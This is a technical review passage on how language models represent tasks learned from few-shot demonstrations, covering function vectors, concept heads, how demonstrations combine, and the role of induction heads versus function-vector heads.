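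Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, tested 12 tasks on six models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. The vectors were differences between the average hidden states of prompts with and without demonstrations, rather than sums of head outputs. Even vectors that gave more than 90% accuracy decoded to incoherent lists of tokens, and on average at most 3.5% of the top 50 tokens were correct outputs for the task. The better a model already did on a task without demonstrations, the better that task responded to the vector (correlations of 0.72 to 0.87), which fits the idea that the vector triggers existing abilities.

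### Adding and subtracting tasks

If vectors stand for operations, it might be possible to combine them. Todd and colleagues tried this with lists such as "Italy, Russia, China, Japan, France". One task is to copy the first item (Italy), another to give its capital (Rome), and a third to copy the last item (France). They combined the three vectors to get one for the capital of the last item (Paris):

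$$v^*_{\text{last capital}} = v_{\text{last copy}} + v_{\text{first capital}} - v_{\text{first copy}}.$$

This would work perfectly if each vector were a sum of two parts, one that selects an item and one that transforms it. Subtracting "first copy" would then cancel "first" and "copy" and leave "last" and "capital". The table compares the composed vector with one extracted directly from prompts for the combined task. Here the accuracies include all queries, even those the model can't answer from demonstrations.

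| Task | Model | Ten demonstrations | Extracted vector | Composed vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of last item | GPT-J | 32% | 15% | 60% |
| | Llama 2 13B | 86% | 73% | 37% |
| | Llama 2 70B | 81% | 91% | 94% |
| French for last item | GPT-J | 45% | 16% | 6% |
| | Llama 2 13B | 75% | 32% | 12% |
| | Llama 2 70B | 84% | 13% | 17% |

GPT-J does much better on capitals with the composed vector than with demonstrations, perhaps because it can recall the capitals but can't reliably infer the combined task from examples. Composition hardly works for translation. The middle-sized Llama model loses half its accuracy on capitals when the composed vector replaces the extracted one. Selection and transformation are thus only partly separable in these vectors, and how separable they are depends on the task and the model.

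### The same relation in another format

Todd and colleagues tested GPT-J's vectors on 20 other prompt templates, where zero-shot accuracy averaged 40.0% with the vector and 6.2% without. In all of these templates, the model gives an open-ended answer after an input. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) varied the prompt format more in *Causality ≠ Invariance*. They presented seven relations, including antonyms and plurals, as open-ended questions in English, open-ended questions in French or Spanish, and English multiple-choice questions with lettered options. They used two Llama 3.1 and two Qwen 2.5 models, with 7 to 72 billion parameters.

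For the same relation, the function vectors from open-ended and multiple-choice prompts were nearly orthogonal. Vectors from the same format were very similar even for different relations, with an average cosine similarity of 0.90 in Llama 3.1 70B. The vectors still grouped by format when the model had to write out the chosen word instead of its letter, which suggests that the formats don't differ only because multiple-choice answers are letters.

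Low similarity doesn't exclude a shared component. Suppose that the vectors from two formats are $u + n_1$ and $u + n_2$, where $u$ carries the relation, $n_1$ and $n_2$ carry the formats, and all three are orthogonal. If $n_1$ and $n_2$ are each three times as long as $u$, the cosine similarity is

$$\frac{\lVert u\rVert^2}{\lVert u\rVert^2 + 9\lVert u\rVert^2} = 0.1,$$

although both vectors contain all of $u$. Nadaf's results also warn against reading too much into angles. Once one knew the task, the similarity between vectors from two templates explained at most another 1.1% of the variation in how well a vector transferred, though these templates were all open-ended.

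Patching provides better evidence that some information is shared across formats. In Llama 3.1 70B, Opiełka and colleagues took head outputs from multiple-choice prompts and inserted them into shuffled open-ended prompts in English. The strongest head raised the probability of the right answer by 0.23 on average, and three of the top five heads were among the usual function-vector heads. These heads therefore carry usable information about the relation from multiple-choice to open-ended prompts. In the opposite direction, the largest effect was only 0.02.

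The researchers also looked for heads whose output depends on the relation and not on the format. For each head, they computed the similarity between its outputs for every pair among 1,050 prompts. They measured how well these similarities correlated with a table holding a 1 for pairs that show the same relation and a 0 for all others. They call the sum of the highest-scoring heads' outputs a concept vector. These heads lie in similar layers to the function-vector heads but hardly overlap with them. In Llama 3.1 70B, only six heads are in the top 100 of both rankings.

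To compare the two kinds of vector, Opiełka and colleagues used prompts with conflicting examples, three antonym pairs followed by two English-to-French pairs. For the query "salty", Llama 3.1 70B initially favoured the French translation and gave "sweet" a probability of 2%. Adding an antonym vector changed the probabilities as follows:

| Source of the antonym vector | Largest rise with function vector | Largest rise with concept vector |
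|---|---|---|
| Open-ended, English | "sweet", +56 points | "sweet", +49 points |
| Open-ended, French | "su" (as in "sucré"), +31 points | "sweet", +54 points |
| Multiple choice, English | opening bracket, +53 points | "sweet", +35 points |

The function vector carried the language or format of its source as well as the relation, whereas the concept vector favoured "sweet" every time. Concept vectors had almost no effect on zero-shot prompts, and patching never identified the attention heads they come from. These vectors seem able to strengthen a relation that the prompt already shows, but not to introduce one.

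If a function vector represents a task, that task must therefore be defined narrowly, as something like "give antonyms as open-ended answers in English". The model also has a more abstract representation of opposites, but mostly in other heads, called concept heads, which don't trigger the task by themselves. Opiełka and colleagues leave open whether the concept heads help the function-vector heads identify the task or only serve as a backup. *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (2025) finds that function vectors from written instructions and from demonstrations rely on different but partly overlapping sets of heads.

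### Heads that work against the answer

The function vector is a sum, and the heads that respond to the task may not all contribute to it in the same direction. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (Wang, 2026) examined this in three Pythia models with 410 million to 1.4 billion parameters. A typical prompt was "3,5,A 1,2,B 4,5,A 2,3,B 6,3,", where the hidden rule is to answer A if the two numbers add up to more than 7. The rules came from two families, one based on comparisons like this and one on divisibility.

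Wang first selected heads that seemed to respond to the demonstrated labels, then changed the rule while keeping the query fixed and measured each head's direct contribution to the answer. Heads that moved the model towards the right label by at least 5% of the full change are writers, and those that moved it away by at least that much are cancellers. Across the six combinations of model and rule family, Wang counted 54 writers and 27 cancellers, with some heads counted twice because they appeared in both families.

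Ablating the cancellers raised accuracy in all six cases, by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points, while ablating the writers lowered it by 0.6 to 23.4 points. These effects can nearly cancel, so ablating both groups together can make the heads appear to do nothing. In the smallest model, on comparison rules, removing the writers reduced the log-probability advantage of the right label by 0.25, removing the cancellers increased it by 0.29, and removing both left it unchanged.

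The ranking method therefore affects which heads are selected. In the invented example above, Todd and colleagues' ranking selects A and B, while ranking by absolute size selects A and C, even though C lowers the probability of the right answer. Wang found the same problem in practice. On comparison rules, the 20 heads with the largest absolute ablation effects in each model included 9 of the 14 cancellers but only 1 of the 27 writers. On divisibility rules, the same ranking mostly recovered writers.

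Todd and colleagues rank heads by signed effect, which should exclude heads that generally oppose the right answer. But their ranking averages over tasks, and a head's role can change between tasks. In the 410-million-parameter model, the cancellers from the comparison rules supported the right answer on antonym prompts, where ablating them lowered the answer's logit by 1.56. A head could therefore be included in $\mathcal{A}$ because it supports the right answer on most tasks, yet oppose it on another. This remains a possibility because Wang did not check how much the writers and cancellers overlap with the heads that Todd and colleagues' method would select.

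The models were also poor at these tasks, choosing the right label only 55 to 61% of the time, where chance is 50%. Ablating writers and cancellers together even raised the smallest model's accuracy on divisibility rules from 55.6% to 64.0%, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the two groups carry out the task between them. Todd and colleagues studied prompts that the model answers correctly, where this kind of opposition may be weaker. Still, a vector can trigger a task even if the heads that respond to it conflict a good deal, so the sum of their outputs can represent the task without every head's output doing so.

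### What function vectors add to task vectors

Function vectors and the task vectors of Hendel and colleagues both come from the final position of few-shot prompts, but they differ in what they contain and how researchers insert them.

| | Task vector | Function vector |
|---|---|---|
| Source | One prompt with a dummy query | Average over 100 prompts |
| Content | Whole hidden state after one layer | Outputs of selected heads from several layers |
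| Insertion | Overwrites the hidden state | Adds to the hidden state |

A task vector shows only that information about the task is present by a certain layer, while a function vector also identifies a few attention heads that can deliver it. When Todd and colleagues added average hidden states to zero-shot prompts in GPT-J, accuracy over the six tasks was 9.5%, compared with 57.5% for function vectors. The 9.5% is not a fair score for Hendel and colleagues' method, because they replace the hidden state rather than add to it. Adding one whole state to another also adds a lot of information unrelated to the task.

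Neither result establishes that the model uses the function vector when it processes real demonstrations. In a normal run, the heads' outputs are never combined into this single vector. One of the ten GPT-J heads in the sum is in layer 24, so inserting the sum at layer 9 gives the next layers information they would not normally receive. Todd and colleagues tested whether this matters by adding each head's output at its own layer instead, which worked about as well on most tasks. The early insertion therefore does not explain why the vector works, but these heads might still be only one of several mechanisms that can produce the same behaviour.

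Adler and colleagues selected heads in Gemma-2-2B without patching, by measuring how far each head's average output on task prompts differs from the output expected based on ordinary text. Only two or three of their ten heads per task were also in the set chosen by indirect effect. Summing the average outputs gave 79% accuracy on antonyms with their heads and 57% with the other set, 96% and 47% on past tenses, and 1% and 91% on capitals. Two largely different sets of heads can thus each trigger antonyms or past tenses, and the success of one set doesn't show that the model normally depends on it.

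The two sets of heads may form a single pathway in which the earlier heads feed the later ones, since Adler and colleagues' heads are mostly in layers 6 to 9 and the others mostly in layers 12 to 15. Inserting vectors can't settle whether they do. Finding out which heads the model needs requires ablating heads on ordinary few-shot prompts, as Yin and Steinhardt did.

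## How do separate examples combine into one vector?

In *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, Entang Wang, Yiwei Wang and colleagues used the vectors of single prompts to find out how much each demonstration contributes to a function vector. They tested six Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters, and their main results are for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2.

### A weighted sum of demonstrations

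To isolate demonstration $i$, they mask attention so that the final token can attend only to that demonstration and the query. The function-vector heads then produce a vector $v_i$. After doing this for every demonstration, they look for the weights that best rebuild the full vector:

$$v(p) \approx \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\, v_i(p).$$

Each weight belongs to a position in the prompt, such as first or second, and is the same for all prompts $p$. With three demonstrations and a batch of 100 prompts, for instance, three weights would have to fit 100 vectors of 2,304 numbers each.

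The rebuilt vectors closely match the actual ones. For prompts with three or five demonstrations, their mean cosine similarity on ten tasks was at least 0.925, and the mean R², the share of variation that the sum accounts for, was at least 0.875. The rebuilt vectors also work when added to zero-shot prompts. In slides from June 2026, the researchers report at least 97% of the actual vectors' accuracy, though the paper says only that the rebuilt vectors recover most of the effect. In tests with 20 demonstrations on two tasks and two Gemma models, R² ranged from 0.69 to 0.90, and the rebuilt vectors reached 82 to 112% of the original accuracy.

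An attention head's output is a weighted sum by definition, but the softmax computes new attention weights for every prompt, so one fixed set of $w_i$ need not fit them all. As a control, Entang Wang and colleagues tried to rebuild each prompt's vector from the $v_i$ of other prompts. This often still gave a cosine similarity of 0.80 to 0.85 and an R² of 0.70 to 0.80, whereas scrambling the directions of the $v_i$ brought both to about zero. Much of the fit therefore comes from what the demonstrations of a task have in common, and a smaller part from the particular demonstrations in the prompt. This similarity also makes the individual weights less certain. For example, if $v_1$ and $v_2$ were identical, weights of 0.3 and 0.3 would give the same sum as 0.5 and 0.1.

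If each demonstration contributes a noisy version of the same task vector, adding more demonstrations should average out the noise. *From Compression to Expression* (2025) found this pattern. With more demonstrations, the vectors for one task varied less, and the vectors for different tasks moved further apart.

### Demonstrations first exchange information

In an ordinary run, a demonstration's contribution also depends on the ones before it. *Contextualize-then-Aggregate* (Bakalova, Veitsman and colleagues, 2025) describes two stages in Gemma 2 2B. In the lower layers, demonstrations take in information from earlier ones (contextualization). In the middle and upper layers, heads at the final token pool the results. The function-vector heads mostly belong to this second stage.

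The evidence comes from Bakalova and colleagues, who cut attention connections between chosen positions by replacing the keys and values with those from a prompt of random words. They first kept only the connections from each demonstration's input to its output, and from the outputs and the query to the final token. The model kept at least 85% of its accuracy on copying, past tenses and naming an athlete's sport, but less than 60% on capitalisation and capital cities. Restoring some connections between demonstrations, mostly neighbouring ones, brought all five tasks to at least 90% with ten demonstrations.

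In the capital-cities task, these restored connections mainly conveyed that the inputs are countries and the outputs are cities. The specific words made no difference, since accuracy didn't fall when the information came from other demonstrations of the same task.

### When most examples fit two rules

Contextualization matters most when some demonstrations are ambiguous. Take the prompt

> let → let, put → put, buy → bought, cut → cut, hit → hit, make → made, set → set, shut → shut, take → took, cost → cost, sing →

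Seven of the ten pairs fit both "copy the word" and "give the past tense". Only "bought", "made" and "took" show that the task is to give the past tense, so the answer should be "sang". Entang Wang and colleagues measured how the function-vector heads distribute their attention on 100 prompts with this layout. The pairs in the table are illustrative, and the percentages are the measured averages.

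| Pair | Attention with demonstrations isolated | Attention in the intact model |
|---|---|---|
| let → let | 6% | 4% |
| put → put | 6% | 5% |
| **buy → bought** | 9% | 27% |
| cut → cut | 7% | 5% |
| hit → hit | 7% | 5% |
| **make → made** | 10% | 18% |
| set → set | 8% | 4% |
| shut → shut | 9% | 5% |
| **take → took** | 13% | 16% |
| cost → cost | 11% | 6% |

The three deciding pairs receive 61% of the attention in the intact model, but 32%, close to an even share, when the demonstrations can't attend to one another. Attention still slightly favors the deciding pairs in that case because of their keys. When the researchers gave the ambiguous pairs keys from unambiguous ones, or the reverse, this preference largely disappeared and attention again depended mostly on position.

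The fitted weights change in the same direction. In prompts with five demonstrations, where only the second and fourth are unambiguous, those two account for 46% of the total weight when the demonstrations are isolated and 77% in the intact model. The weight of the last demonstration, which is ambiguous, drops from 0.35 to −0.01. On ordinary tasks, contextualization mostly evens out attention that would otherwise favour the most recent examples, and does not select particular ones.

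The shift also affects the model's answer. On past-tense prompts with seven ambiguous pairs out of ten, Bakalova and colleagues measured 95% accuracy for the full model and 56% when demonstrations could not exchange information. Most errors were copies of the query. They then tested which demonstrations need information from the others. Replacing the keys and values of the ambiguous pairs had little effect, but replacing those of the deciding pairs lowered accuracy drastically, even when the replacements came from a prompt containing only unambiguous past-tense pairs. The activations at "bought" must therefore reflect the ambiguous pairs elsewhere in the prompt, and a clean past-tense signal is not enough to override them.

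### Where the heads look and what they move

Contextualization could improve the function vector by changing the attention weights, through keys and attention queries, or by changing the values that the heads move. Entang Wang and colleagues separated the two with a two-by-two intervention. They took the keys and attention queries from either the isolated run (0) or the intact run (1), did the same for the values, and measured the zero-shot accuracy $F$ of each resulting vector. The contribution of the attention weights is their average effect under the two settings of the values:

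$$\phi_{\text{attention}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[F(1,0) - F(0,0)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[F(1,1) - F(0,1)\big].$$

The contribution of the values is calculated the same way. Suppose that accuracy is 30% when the attention weights and values both come from the isolated run, 50% when only the attention weights come from the intact run, 28% when only the values do, and 54% when both do. The attention weights contribute 23 points, the average of 20 (50 − 30) and 26 (54 − 28). The values contribute 1 point, the average of −2 (28 − 30) and 4 (54 − 50). The two contributions add up to the full gain of 24 points.

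The researchers repeated this for every combination of model, task, number of demonstrations and layout, and counted how often each contribution reached five percentage points. Some combinations count in both of the first two rows.

| Contribution of at least five points | Ambiguous tasks (180 combinations) | Ordinary tasks (90 combinations) |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 146 | 37 |
| Values | 56 | 17 |
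| Neither | 31 | 48 |

The benefit thus comes mostly from where the heads attend. The values often add to the gain, but sometimes they have no effect or lower accuracy. Entang Wang and colleagues don't have an explanation for this variation.

They also tested whether the demonstrations or the query had more influence on the attention. In one of their ambiguous tasks, the vector's accuracy was 52% in the intact model. It fell to 39% when the attention query at the final token came from a prompt with a different query, and to 19% when it came from a prompt with unrelated demonstrations. Most ambiguous tasks followed this pattern, but for capitalisation the query mattered more.

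### Detecting a task and carrying it out

Sparse autoencoders make it easier to see what the final token collects from each demonstration. These networks rewrite an activation as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large learned dictionary. In *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuits For Studying In-Context Learning*, Kharlapenko, Shabalin and colleagues (2025) used them to decompose task vectors in the first-generation Gemma 2B. Simply running a task vector through the autoencoder gave many irrelevant features, so they adjusted the features' strengths by gradient descent to keep the vector's effect on zero-shot prompts with as few features as possible. This removed about 70% of the active features.

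Some of the remaining features were what they call task-execution features. In few-shot prompts, 90% of their activation falls on the arrows, where the model is about to give an answer. The antonym feature is also active in ordinary text, for example on "and" in "hot and cold". Adding a single execution feature to a zero-shot prompt improved predictions on that feature's task and usually had little effect on unrelated tasks.

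A second group, the task-detection features, is active almost exclusively on the outputs of demonstrations, such as "cold" in "hot → cold", where the task can be inferred from the completed pair. These features help activate the execution features. When Kharlapenko and colleagues ablated a task's main detection feature while holding the attention weights fixed, the matching execution feature usually became much weaker. The link was weak for two tasks, naming a person's profession and turning verbs into gerunds.

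Detection features seem to be part of what the heads pool at the final token. But the study traced the features over all demonstrations combined, so its results can't show whether each pair activates its detection feature independently. The circuits are also incomplete, since 500 features, counted separately for each type of token, recovered only about 60% of the model's performance. Tokens between the examples may matter less than expected. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) found that the task's identity stays readable throughout the prompt, but that hidden states able to transfer the task to a zero-shot prompt form only at certain tokens.

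### Prompts that mix tasks

If the effects of separate demonstrations add together, a prompt with examples of two tasks should produce a vector between those of the two tasks. *Everything Everywhere All at Once* (Xiong, Cai et al., 2024) tested GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and Qwen 1.5 72B on prompts with 20 demonstrations of each of three or four tasks, in random order. In one prompt, the tasks were to write a sum in digits, in English, in French or in Spanish. For the query "91 + 83", the four correct answers received probabilities of 52%, 13%, 11% and 22%, respectively. The models thus give some tasks more probability than others, but still assign probability to several when they begin to answer. After the first token, they usually continue with only one task.

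In Llama 3 8B, the task vectors from mixed prompts lay roughly between those of the single tasks, in proportion to the numbers of examples. Xiong and colleagues then built a blend themselves,

$$v_\lambda = \lambda\, v_{\text{German}} + (1-\lambda)\, v_{\text{Italian}},$$

and patched it into prompts with only a query. The German and Italian answers were in most cases the two most likely outputs, but irrelevant outputs received much more probability than with real mixed prompts, and the probabilities followed $\lambda$ less closely. A blended vector therefore explains only part of the behaviour.

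*Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) presents stronger evidence against the idea that the model simply picks the most likely task. In a setting where the true probability of each task is known, blends of task vectors gave low errors even when several tasks were about equally likely. A rule that always picks one task can't do this, even with the exact probabilities.

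### Does the sum involve error correction?

None of these results requires repeated error correction. The construction by von Oswald and colleagues can take a second step only if the demonstrations attend to one another. When Bakalova and colleagues cut those connections, the model kept most of its accuracy on three of the five tasks. When the task was to name an athlete's sport, the pooled information could even come from pairs that matched athletes with the wrong sports, although an algorithm that fitted those pairs would learn the wrong answers.

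A single gradient step from zero is harder to exclude, because the weight it fits is also a sum over the demonstrations, of the products $y_i x_i^{\top}$. This weight doesn't depend on the query, so a function vector could hold something like it. Bakalova and colleagues found that accuracy hardly changed when the pooling heads' keys or attention queries came from other prompts for the same task. That result doesn't exclude a gradient step, because similarity to the query affects how much each demonstration counts only when the model applies the fitted weight to the query.

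The shift of attention towards deciding pairs doesn't show whether the model learns by correcting errors either. An error-correcting learner that starts out copying makes no error on "let → let" and a large one on "buy → bought", so it would learn mainly from the deciding pairs. But the same shift can occur without an error signal. Entang Wang and colleagues analyse a simplified one-layer transformer that has to identify which of two known tasks a prompt shows. They prove that its best solution ignores ambiguous examples whenever the prompt also contains unambiguous ones.

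The two explanations differ in what should happen to later examples. Once an error-correcting learner has picked up the past tense from "bought" and "made", it should predict "took" with little error, so "take → took" should add little to the vector, even though it distinguishes the two rules just as well. In the table above, attention to the deciding pairs does fall, from 27% to 18% to 16%. But in the five-demonstration prompts, the fitted weight falls from the first deciding pair to the second on three of the five ambiguous tasks and rises on the other two.

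A better measurement would keep one pair fixed, say "take → took", and vary how well the earlier pairs predict its output. If $p$ is the probability the model gives "took" just before the word appears, the error is $1-p$. With error correction, the pair's contribution $w_i v_i$ should shrink as $p$ approaches 1. The contribution could also shrink if the model were choosing among known tasks, so one would then need to patch the model's provisional prediction, leaving the text unchanged, and see whether the contribution changes. It would not change if the model took only a single optimization step from zero, because the error would then be just the demonstrated output.

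The closest existing test uses sentence structure. English speakers can say "gave the child the ball" or "gave the ball to the child", and most verbs prefer one form. People tend to reuse a form they have just heard or read, especially if it was unusual for the verb, as one would expect if they learn from errors. Zhou, Frank and McCoy (2024) introduced this as a test for language models in *Is In-Context Learning a Type of Error-Driven Learning?* and found that the models also shifted more toward the form they had just seen when the sentence was surprising.

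Zhou, McCoy and Frank (2026), in *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables*, then checked whether activation vectors reproduce the effect. They extracted hidden states from Llama 2 13B at the verb, after sentences with one of the two forms, and added them to new sentences without that context. From layer 15 on, the vectors made the model favour the form they came from. With the full prompt, surprising sentences produce a larger shift, but their vectors did not. The vectors contained information resembling an error, meaning the difference between the verb's usual preference and the form that actually appeared. Editing this information changed the model's preference as an error-driven account predicts. So if the model does correct errors, adding one vector doesn't reproduce the process. Zhou and colleagues limit this conclusion to vectors taken at the verb, and note that their error measure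 partly reflects which form the sentences used.

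## Do few-shot tasks depend on induction heads or on function-vector heads?

The first studies to ablate attention heads on few-shot tasks attributed few-shot performance to induction heads. Yin and Steinhardt attribute it to function-vector heads instead, and argue that the earlier studies accidentally ablated some function-vector heads along with the induction heads.

### The evidence for induction heads

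Bansal, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning*, studied OPT-66B, which has 4,608 attention heads, on 14 tasks such as reading comprehension and common-sense reasoning. They estimated each head's importance by how sensitive the loss on the right answer is to that head, then removed heads starting with the least important. Average accuracy hardly changed until about 70% of the heads were gone. The unimportant heads also tended to have low induction scores. This suggests that induction heads are often among the important ones, but they never removed only the induction heads.

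In *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, Crosbie and Shutova (2024) ranked the heads in Llama 3 8B and InternLM2-20B by their attention on repeated random tokens, then replaced the outputs of the top 1% or 3% with averages. As a control, they did the same to randomly chosen heads from the same layers. In some tasks, the model had to label a string of letters "Foo" if it followed a pattern and "Bar" if it didn't. In others, it had to label pairs of words, for example "Foo" for a fruit and an animal and "Bar" for a piece of furniture and a profession. The table gives accuracy in Llama 3 8B with ten demonstrations, where chance is 50%.

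| "Foo" pattern | Intact model | Without top 1% induction | Without random 1% | Without top 3% induction | Without random 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X H X H | 91.3% | 59.7% | 85.9% | 51.5% | 79.7% |
| V D D D | 91.5% | 67.9% | 86.5% | 52.9% | 84.6% |
| fruit, animal | 99.4% | 96.2% | 99.3% | 69.4% | 98.3% |

Crosbie and Shutova measured how much ten demonstrations improve accuracy over none on ordinary classification datasets. Removing the top 1% of induction heads from Llama 3 8B reduced this improvement by 64% on SUBJ, a dataset of subjective and objective sentences, while removing random heads reduced it by 12%. On SST-2, the model without those induction heads did worse with ten demonstrations than with none.

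Crosbie and Shutova then left the heads in place but stopped them from attending to tokens that had followed similar tokens earlier in the prompt. In Llama 3 8B, this hurt performance about as much as removing the heads, and in InternLM2-20B it usually hurt more. They conclude that the heads work by matching and copying. But at the final colon of a prompt, the tokens that followed earlier colons are the labels, and function-vector heads also attend mostly to the outputs of the demonstrations. Blocking this attention would therefore disable both heads that copy labels and heads that extract the task from them.

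### Ablation with exclusion

Yin and Steinhardt compared induction heads and function-vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters: seven Pythia models, four versions of GPT-2, and Llama 2 7B. They gave every head an induction score and a function-vector score. The function-vector score is the head's average indirect effect on shuffled-label prompts. In seven of the models, no head was in the top 2% on both scores. In the other five, the overlap was 5 to 15%.

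But the two scores are correlated. In most models, the top function-vector heads were on average around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and the top induction heads were about as high on the function-vector score. In Llama 2 7B, for example, the top 2% is about 20 of 1,024 heads. A function-vector head at the 92nd percentile for induction would rank about 80th, too low to count as a top induction head, but removing the top 10% of heads by induction score (102 heads) would still remove it.

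Yin and Steinhardt therefore introduced ablation with exclusion. When they remove induction heads, they skip any head in the top 2% by function-vector score, and vice versa. If $H$ is the set of all heads, and $I_{2\%}$ and $F_{2\%}$ are the top 2% by induction score $S_I$ and function-vector score $S_F$, the two sets of $n$ heads to remove are

$$A_I(n) = \operatorname{top}_n\big(H \setminus F_{2\%};\ S_I\big), \qquad A_F(n) = \operatorname{top}_n\big(H \setminus I_{2\%};\ S_F\big).$$

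They removed between 1% and 20% of the heads and measured few-shot accuracy on 19 tasks that they had not used to calculate the function-vector scores for this experiment. Without exclusion, removing function-vector heads reduced accuracy the most, but removing induction heads also reduced it more than removing random heads, which agrees with the earlier studies. As they removed more heads, the two sets of heads and their effects on accuracy became more similar.

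The effect of removing induction heads mostly disappeared when those that are also function-vector heads were left in place. In models with more than 1 billion parameters, removing the remaining induction heads hurt accuracy about as little as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads that are not induction heads still hurt accuracy a lot, and the gap between the two effects widened with model size. The two kinds of heads mattered about equally only in the smallest model, which has 70 million parameters.

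This is good evidence that larger models don't need specialised induction heads for these tasks, though the comparison somewhat favours function-vector heads. Researchers select function-vector heads for their effect on few-shot answers but induction heads for where they attend, so we should expect function-vector heads to matter more for few-shot accuracy. Using separate tasks for selection and testing only partly corrects for this. Exclusion also leaves intact the heads that score high on both measures. These may take over the copying once the specialised induction heads are removed, and the experiment doesn't show which of their two roles the model relies on.

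Accidental removal of function-vector heads is also a less clear explanation for Crosbie and Shutova's results. In Llama 3 8B, the top 1% of heads by induction score is only about ten heads. If the model's function-vector heads typically rank about 80th for induction, as in the example, few of them would be in that group, although removing one or two strong ones might be enough to produce the results. Yin and Steinhardt did not test this model. The tasks also differ. Crosbie and Shutova's prompts all contain the labels "Foo" and "Bar", so a head that finds the right demonstration can copy the answer.

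Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026), in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, repeated ablation with exclusion on three 36-layer models: an ordinary transformer with 3 billion parameters, a model that started with four layers and grew during training by duplicating some of them, and a model that applied the same block of eight layers twice. In all three, removing function-vector heads hurt few-shot performance on 19 tasks more than removing induction heads did. But when the researchers removed a larger share of the heads, losing induction heads hurt the grown and looped models more than the ordinary one. How much a model relies on each kind of head thus depends partly on how its designers build up its depth.

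### Why the token-loss difference gives another ranking

Yin and Steinhardt also measured the token-loss difference on 10,000 texts. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads reduced this difference more than removing function-vector heads did, although the gap narrowed as models grew. In models with fewer than 160 million parameters, removing either kind had little more effect than removing random heads. They think their conclusion differs from that of Olsson and colleagues mainly because of the choice of measure.

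One reason for the reversal is that the measure is a subtraction. Suppose that the loss is 3.0 at the 50th token and 2.6 at the 500th, and that removing two groups of heads has these effects:

| | Loss at token 50 | Loss at token 500 | Token-loss difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 3.0 | 2.6 | 0.4 |
| Without group A | 3.3 | 2.9 | 0.4 |
| Without group B | 3.0 | 2.8 | 0.2 |

Removing group A harms both predictions more than removing group B does, but only removing group B changes the token-loss difference. Kapl and colleagues found roughly this pattern when they removed 9% of the heads. The damage from removing function-vector heads appeared early in the text and then levelled off, while the damage from removing induction heads kept growing with position. In the ordinary model, induction heads had the larger effect on the token-loss difference, but function-vector heads mattered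 more for prediction, even for late tokens. In the grown and looped models, induction heads eventually mattered more.

The other reason is that ordinary text contains a lot of repetition. In *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) calculated that 31.7% of tokens in their training data complete a pair of tokens that appeared earlier in the same context. When they recomputed the token-loss difference for texts in which exact copying could predict neither the 50th nor the 500th token, the sudden improvement early in training that Olsson and colleagues had linked to induction heads disappeared.

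### From induction head to function-vector head

Yin and Steinhardt measured both kinds of head at eight training checkpoints for each Pythia model. Induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads around step 16,000. These steps are approximate because there were so few checkpoints, but induction heads appeared first in every model. Their induction scores rose sharply and then levelled off or fell slightly, while function-vector scores kept rising until the end of training.

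Many function-vector heads started out with high induction scores, sometimes as high as those of the specialised induction heads. Their induction scores then fell as their function-vector scores rose. Yin and Steinhardt found no change in the opposite direction, since the heads that ended up as induction heads had low function-vector scores throughout.

Yin and Steinhardt offer two conjectures. One is that induction heads are an early version of function-vector heads, a simple mechanism that helps the model learn a more effective one and is then replaced by it. The one-way change from induction heads to function-vector heads supports this. Function-vector heads also appear later and in slightly deeper layers, which might mean that they perform a more complex computation. Removing specialised induction heads from fully trained models has little effect, which is also consistent with the conjecture.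 But some function-vector heads never had a high induction score, so the conjecture can't explain all of them. Yin and Steinhardt suggested removing induction heads during training to see whether function-vector heads still develop.

Şahin and colleagues came close to running this experiment. They trained two models with 1 billion parameters on the same text, but in one of them, called Hapax, the loss left out every token that an induction head could have predicted, so learning to copy didn't lower its loss. At step 5,000, Hapax continued repeated random sequences correctly 13.3% of the time, compared with 93.7% for the ordinary model. A third model, whose loss left out the same number of tokens at random, scored 93.5%, so the smaller number of training tokens doesn't explain the difference. Only one of Hapax's 128 heads exceeded 80% on the induction score at any point in training, compared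 with 12 in the ordinary model.

Hapax nevertheless learned to perform tasks from demonstrations. On 34 tasks that require a new answer, such as naming a capital, its average accuracy with five demonstrations was 19.5%, compared with 20.6% for the ordinary model. When the researchers left out demonstrations that shared the query's answer, so that neither model could copy it, Hapax scored 22.1% and the ordinary model 15.1%. Hapax still developed function-vector heads and depended on them for these tasks. Both models also began to learn the tasks at about the same time. In the Pythia models, few-shot accuracy had started to rise as induction heads emerged, which had seemed to show that copying was responsible for the early gains.

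The experiment is strong evidence against the claim that function-vector heads can develop only after strong copying heads have formed. It leaves open a weaker version of the conjecture, because some heads in Hapax still attended to the token after an earlier match, though many of them then lowered that token's score. This attention might be a useful starting point for a function-vector head whether or not the head copies anything. The main results come from one training run per condition, and accuracy was low in both models, though a comparison at 2.8 billion parameters showed similar trends.

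The other conjecture is that a function-vector head combines induction with some further mechanism. On this view, a head's induction score falls because the head divides its attention among more tasks, even though it still does induction. This would explain why induction scores and function-vector scores are correlated. Yin and Steinhardt themselves object that removing function-vector heads without notable induction scores still hurts few-shot performance a lot, which is hard to explain if the heads need both parts to work.

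The objection is weaker if "induction" includes matching more abstract patterns. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studied addition problems in which every answer is one too high. Several attention heads, arranged much like an induction circuit, write the function "add one" at the equals sign, each contributing a different piece. These heads find the earlier examples but carry over an operation instead of a token. Such a head could score low on repeated random tokens because that test measures only attention to the token after an exact match.

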